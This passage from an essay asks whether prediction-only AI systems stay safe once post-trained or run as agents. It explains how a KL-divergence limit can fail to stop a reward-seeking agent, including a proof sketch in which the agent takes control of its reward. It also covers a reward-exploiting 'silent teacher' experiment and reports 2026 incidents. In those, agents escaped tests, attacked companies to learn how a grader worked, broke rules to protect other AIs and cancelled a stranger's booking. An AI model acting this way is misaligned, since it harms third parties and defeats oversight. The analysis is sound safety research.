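The evidence that these representations drive the model's choices is weaker. Replacing activity at a single layer to suggest a different grid didn't change the model's moves, which changed only when the researchers did this at every layer at once. The goal also came from the prompt, so the study mainly shows a capacity for planning.

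One result does hint that the model kept a tendency from training. When a grid had two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association influenced its actions against the instructions in the prompt. This could be a simple habit rather than a goal, and to find out, researchers would need to test whether the model plans ways to get keys when they become harder to reach. The experiment also can't show whether the model learned the association in pre-training or later.

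### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a base model has a goal that stays the same when the character changes. A test would need documents by many kinds of author, a model trained only to predict, and a way to detect any preference the model has, even when nobody in the document shares it.

Researchers who suspect that a model favours keeping AI systems running could collect council minutes that weren't in its training data and stop each one just before a vote on whether to switch off an AI system. If councils voted to keep the system in 40% of these cases, a well-calibrated predictor should give that outcome an average probability of about 40%. A model that gives it 55% might have a preference, or might just be bad at predicting council votes. To find out which, the researchers could run the same test on votes about whether to keep old heating systems. If the model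 is accurate about heating but overestimates how often AI systems are kept running, and makes the same error in court rulings, engineers' reports and novels, it becomes more plausible that the system has a goal of its own.

A shared error could still come from the training text, for example if it over-represents stories in which AI survives, so the researchers would have to look inside the network for a common cause. If changing one pattern of activity removed the error from every kind of document, they could test whether that pattern also leads the model to compare outputs by their consequences. They could also let the model's outputs affect a simulated council and vary which output would keep the AI running. As in the test with football and opera fans, a goal-seeking model should switch to whichever output kept the AI running. A model that waited for real deployment to pursue its goal could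 still pass, so the simulation would have to be convincing.

Researchers could start with the four models that Tice and colleagues have released, since these differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on and exist in versions without post-training. Training each model took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one advanced chip. But a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too weak to form or pursue a long-term plan, so finding no goal in it would tell researchers little about a much larger one. They would have to repeat the experiment on base models close to the size of the leading systems, and companies rarely give outside researchers access to such models.

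## Are today's deployed systems still prediction-only?

Few people use a base model directly. Developers usually train it further and connect it to other software before releasing it as a chat assistant or an agent. Weather models and many risk scores are still prediction-only systems, but the best-known AI products aren't. An argument that pure predictors are safe therefore doesn't automatically apply to those products.

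### What developers add to a base model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good responses. This stage uses the same next-token loss as pre-training (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The model is still only predicting recorded text, although people chose that text to show how an assistant should behave.

The next stage is often preference training. Developers give the model two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which automatic checks score their responses. At these stages the model stops being prediction-only, because training favours responses for being preferred or for passing the checks.

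The order of the training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their finished versions. OLMo 2 goes through the three stages in the order above, while Apertus 1.5 has reinforcement learning before preference training and a further alignment stage at the end. The developers of OLMo 3 also released a version that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so a single stage can be enough to make a model no longer prediction-only.

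Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin warns against picturing the resulting assistant as a neutral predictor with a removable filter on top. Anyone who makes a safety argument about the base model therefore can't assume that the assistant still contains that model unchanged.

Unlike pre-training, training on long tasks also rewards an agent for preparing for later events. Suppose a programming agent takes 200 steps before a checker tests its work. If the work passes, training can make all 200 steps more likely, including an early one that helped only because the agent needed its result at step 150. Sceptics of deceptive alignment couldn't find this kind of pressure in pre-training.

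### How a loop turns predictions into actions

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model becomes one when a program repeats these steps:

1. The program puts the goal, the history so far and any saved notes into a prompt.
2. The model outputs probabilities for the next tokens, and the program draws text from them.
3. If the text is a command, such as a web search or a database query, the program runs it.
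4. The program adds the result to the history and returns to the first step.

The policy is then:

probability of an action, given the history = P(text of the command | prompt containing the history)

This loop doesn't change the network. Lin points out that the network can still work as a decision-making controller, even though each call only predicts tokens. One of his examples is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

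Rare outputs matter more when an agent runs for a long time. If a model gives a harmful command a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, an agent that takes 5,000 steps has about a 39% chance of issuing it at least once. The command and its result then stay in the agent's history and may make similar commands more likely.

Running a model in a loop and training it with rewards are separate departures from pure prediction. A base model in a loop acts as whatever character its history suggests, so the danger is the one described earlier for predicted agents. A model rewarded for task success may have tendencies that no author in its training text had, but it can do little with them if people only read its answers. Commercial agents are generally both trained with rewards and run in a loop.

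### Why staying close to a predictor may not be enough

Developers often try to keep the base model's ordinary behaviour during reinforcement learning by limiting how far the new policy can move from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new policy ‖ base model) = average of ln(P_new / P_base) over what the new policy does

If an agent always takes an action to which the base model gave a 1% probability, its divergence from the base model is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. If the base model gave the action a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules the action out. Limiting the divergence therefore seems to preserve whatever restraint the base model learned from people.

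*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Stuart Russell, 2025) argues that the limit on an agent's divergence from the base model can fail because that model only predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose trusted staff never delete an audit log, but the base model gives deletion a 1% chance. That prediction is nearly perfect, since the staff diverge from the model by only 0.01 nats. But an agent that always deletes the log diverges from the base model by 4.6 nats and from the staff by an infinite amount. Pre-training keeps the staff's divergence from the model small but doesn't limit the agent's divergence from the staff.

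Their main theorem shows that the gap can be large enough for an agent to abandon human behaviour altogether. It assumes an ideal predictor that uses Solomonoff induction, the method that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. The preprint outlines the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some program describes how the trusted people behave.
2. Another program describes the same behaviour until some event E, and then switches to whatever earns nearly the most reward.
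3. If E has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well. If the second is n bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the first.
4. Once E happens, an agent can follow the second program at a total cost of at most about n bits of divergence, however long it continues.

The number of bits depends partly on how hard the reward and the event are to describe. "Maximise the sum of your rewards" is a very short description, and some events that have never happened are also easy to describe.

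Cohen and Hutter point out that a rule with exceptions to human behaviour is longer and so gets less weight. If an exception takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, anyone who only runs the imitator will almost never see it. Reinforcement learning changes this because it searches for behaviour that earns reward, however unlikely that behaviour was at first. Switching to the exception adds at most 693 nats (1,000 bits) to the agent's divergence from the imitator, and adds it only once. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, which is enough for the switch.

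More training data hardly helps, because the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex only very slowly as experience accumulates. The paper proves that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate, the researchers compare the simplest new event in someone's past month with the simplest new event in their second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

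The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy can stay within the limit. The conclusion that such a policy would be catastrophic also depends on assuming that the reward is imperfect and that the surest way to get nearly all of it is to take control of the reward from people.

### The silent teacher

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open base model. A reinforcement learning agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, another program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the rating was the agent's reward. Over each 256-token conversation, the agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

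With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the short exchanges left room for many of them. The agent used most of its nats in the first few turns, because once the silence was established, the base model assigned high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on staying silent, and did so only part of the time. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

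A divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The base model apparently overestimated how often this happens because the behaviour is simple, and the agent exploited the error. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small divergence per token did not prevent them.

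This is good evidence that reward can make a predictor behave in simple, unhuman ways while diverging little from its original predictions, but it doesn't confirm the whole argument. The experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies have short descriptions, because silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian predictor. And the agent had a fixed budget for divergence, whereas developers normally subtract a penalty for divergence at each token. The researchers tried the normal method first, but the penalty stopped affecting the agent's behaviour once it had found a sufficiently rewarding strategy.

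A commenter on a forum post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues about the paper objected that if a system can work out what would earn reward in a new situation, it can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there, so imitation may be at least as good a guide as reward. Another commenter replied that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it took steps they would never have taken. The reply seems right for tasks where success is easy to check, and developers increasingly train agents on such tasks.

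The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from the help-asking imitator described earlier. As long as that imitator's guarantee holds, an agent within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the person. But the imitator is still intractable, and an agent kept close to it would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

### AI forecasters

Most AI forecasters are agents, although they seem closest to pure prediction because their only product is a probability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a typical one is a leading chat model with a program that guides it through a long research process. The blog's author asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%.

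AI systems now forecast very well. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, a caveat the institute also lists. These results come largely from post-trained models with tools, so they don't show how well a system trained only to predict would do.

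Some developers now train models to forecast. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the startup Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions whose answers were already known, using the Brier score as the reward. The model's score on new questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of the leading general models in the comparison. Other software had gathered the background information before training began, so the model learned only to turn fixed notes into probabilities. This stage is close to pure prediction, since no forecast could affect a past event, but the model had already been through ordinary post-training.

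*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded the research. Its model searched dated news articles, read them and ran calculations before each forecast, and one version kept a notebook from one date to the next. Training on 1,028 past events reduced the model's Brier penalty on one benchmark from 0.731 to 0.626. The model in *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) learned to search less, with attempts per forecast falling from 3.8 to 2.25, and ended up forecasting about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. In both cases, training reinforces searches that lead to better scores. So far the searches have only given the models better information, but a model that learns to take steps that improve its score is doing more than reporting what it believes.

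Even when the reward is a proper score, training doesn't always favour honest forecasts. A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can shift the target away from the true probability. By their formula, a model whose answers vary slightly around a correct 70% would be pushed towards about 84%, and the target would rise further as the model's answers rose. Ye and colleagues left out the division, as did Mantic.

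*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained forecasting agents on events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening the agents search the web and make forecasts, and the next evening the system looks up the outcomes and uses them to update the models. Because this is reinforcement learning on live outcomes, if traders or officials began to act on the forecasts, training would reward forecasts that helped bring about the outcomes they predicted. This can't happen with some questions, such as the paper's example of the temperature in Dallas, which a forecast can't change. Training on old questions avoids the problem entirely, because their outcomes are already fixed.

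### Where current systems fall

Weather models are the clearest remaining case of pure prediction. The European weather centre ECMWF has run AIFS ENS v2 since May 2026. It produces a set of 51 global forecasts four times a day, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0*. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains that the first version learned mainly from reconstructions of past weather between 1979 and 2017. Its training used a proper scoring rule. The public version of Google's WeatherNext 2 learned from data up to the end of 2025, according to *WeatherNext 3* (2026). Training on newer weather data doesn't create a feedback loop, because forecasts don't affect the weather.

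| System | What its training rewards | What its outputs can do | Prediction-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Accuracy on recorded weather | Inform people | Yes |
| Risk score | Accuracy on recorded outcomes | Trigger decisions under the operator's rules | Usually, but retraining can bring in the effects of earlier scores |
| Base model | Accuracy on recorded text | Nothing, unless someone puts it in a loop | Yes |
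| Forecaster built on a chat model | Approval and correct answers, from earlier post-training | Run searches and subagents | No |
| Forecaster rewarded on past questions | The same, then accuracy on events it can't affect | Run searches and calculations, in some designs | No, though the last stage comes close |
| Forecaster rewarded on live questions | The same, then accuracy on events it might affect | Run searches | No |
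| Chat assistant | Approval and correct answers | Inform people and often use tools | No |
| Agent | Approval and success at tasks | Run commands, send messages and change files | No |

The arguments that pure predictors are safe therefore apply most directly to narrow systems, such as weather models, and to systems that few people use, such as base models.

### The 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lu and Bengio (2026) in *AI Safety*, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test's automatic grader worked. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. In a more ordinary case, a user asked an agent whether it could move him up a gym's waiting list, and it cancelled another customer's place.

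The models in these incidents were post-trained and had goals, tools and permission to act. Lu and Bengio contrast LawZero's Predictor with current frontier models, whose training rewards the effects of their outputs. An agent that attacks a company to satisfy a grader behaves as one might expect after training on graded tasks. The incidents are therefore strong evidence about such agents but weak evidence about systems that only predict.

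Prediction may still have contributed. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation of human drives could explain behaviour that doesn't help with the user's goal, such as breaking rules to protect other AI systems. Some agents also wrote excuses that sound very human. One pointed out that its peers were doing the same thing. Researchers could put a base model and its post-trained version in the same simulated test and compare how often each breaks the rules. If the base model broke them just as often, imitation would be the better explanation, although the base model might use the tools too poorly for a fair comparison.

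### Commercial pressure

A company with a safe predictor would have good reasons to turn it into something else. Tools roughly doubled the best score on the genetics questions, and reinforcement learning moved Mantic's model from behind the leading systems to slightly ahead of them. Customers also pay for forecasts because they want to act on them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, and a founder of Mantic says some customers already use its forecasts when making trading decisions. FutureSearch bets its own money on questions where its AI disagrees with the market.

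The companies also offer conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. If conditional forecasts improve, a short program could use them to compare a client's options and carry out the best one. Even Bengio, who wants a predictor with no preferences about outcomes, has extended his design to agents.

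Not every product faces this pressure. A weather service gains little from a model that acts, and a fund loses money if its forecaster misleads it. The reward-trained forecasters described above were all rewarded for accuracy, so commercial interest seems to have led developers to add tools and search sooner than rewards for influence. A company can also leave the forecaster's training unchanged and have a separate program, which people can inspect, make the decisions.

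The risk would be greater if a fund trained its forecaster directly on trading profits. Suppose the fund has bet against a bank's shares and then publishes a forecast that depositors will withdraw their money. If the forecast causes a panic, the panic itself raises the forecaster's reward, even if the forecast was badly wrong. With the Brier score, a panic would improve the forecaster's score only if it made the outcome easier to predict.
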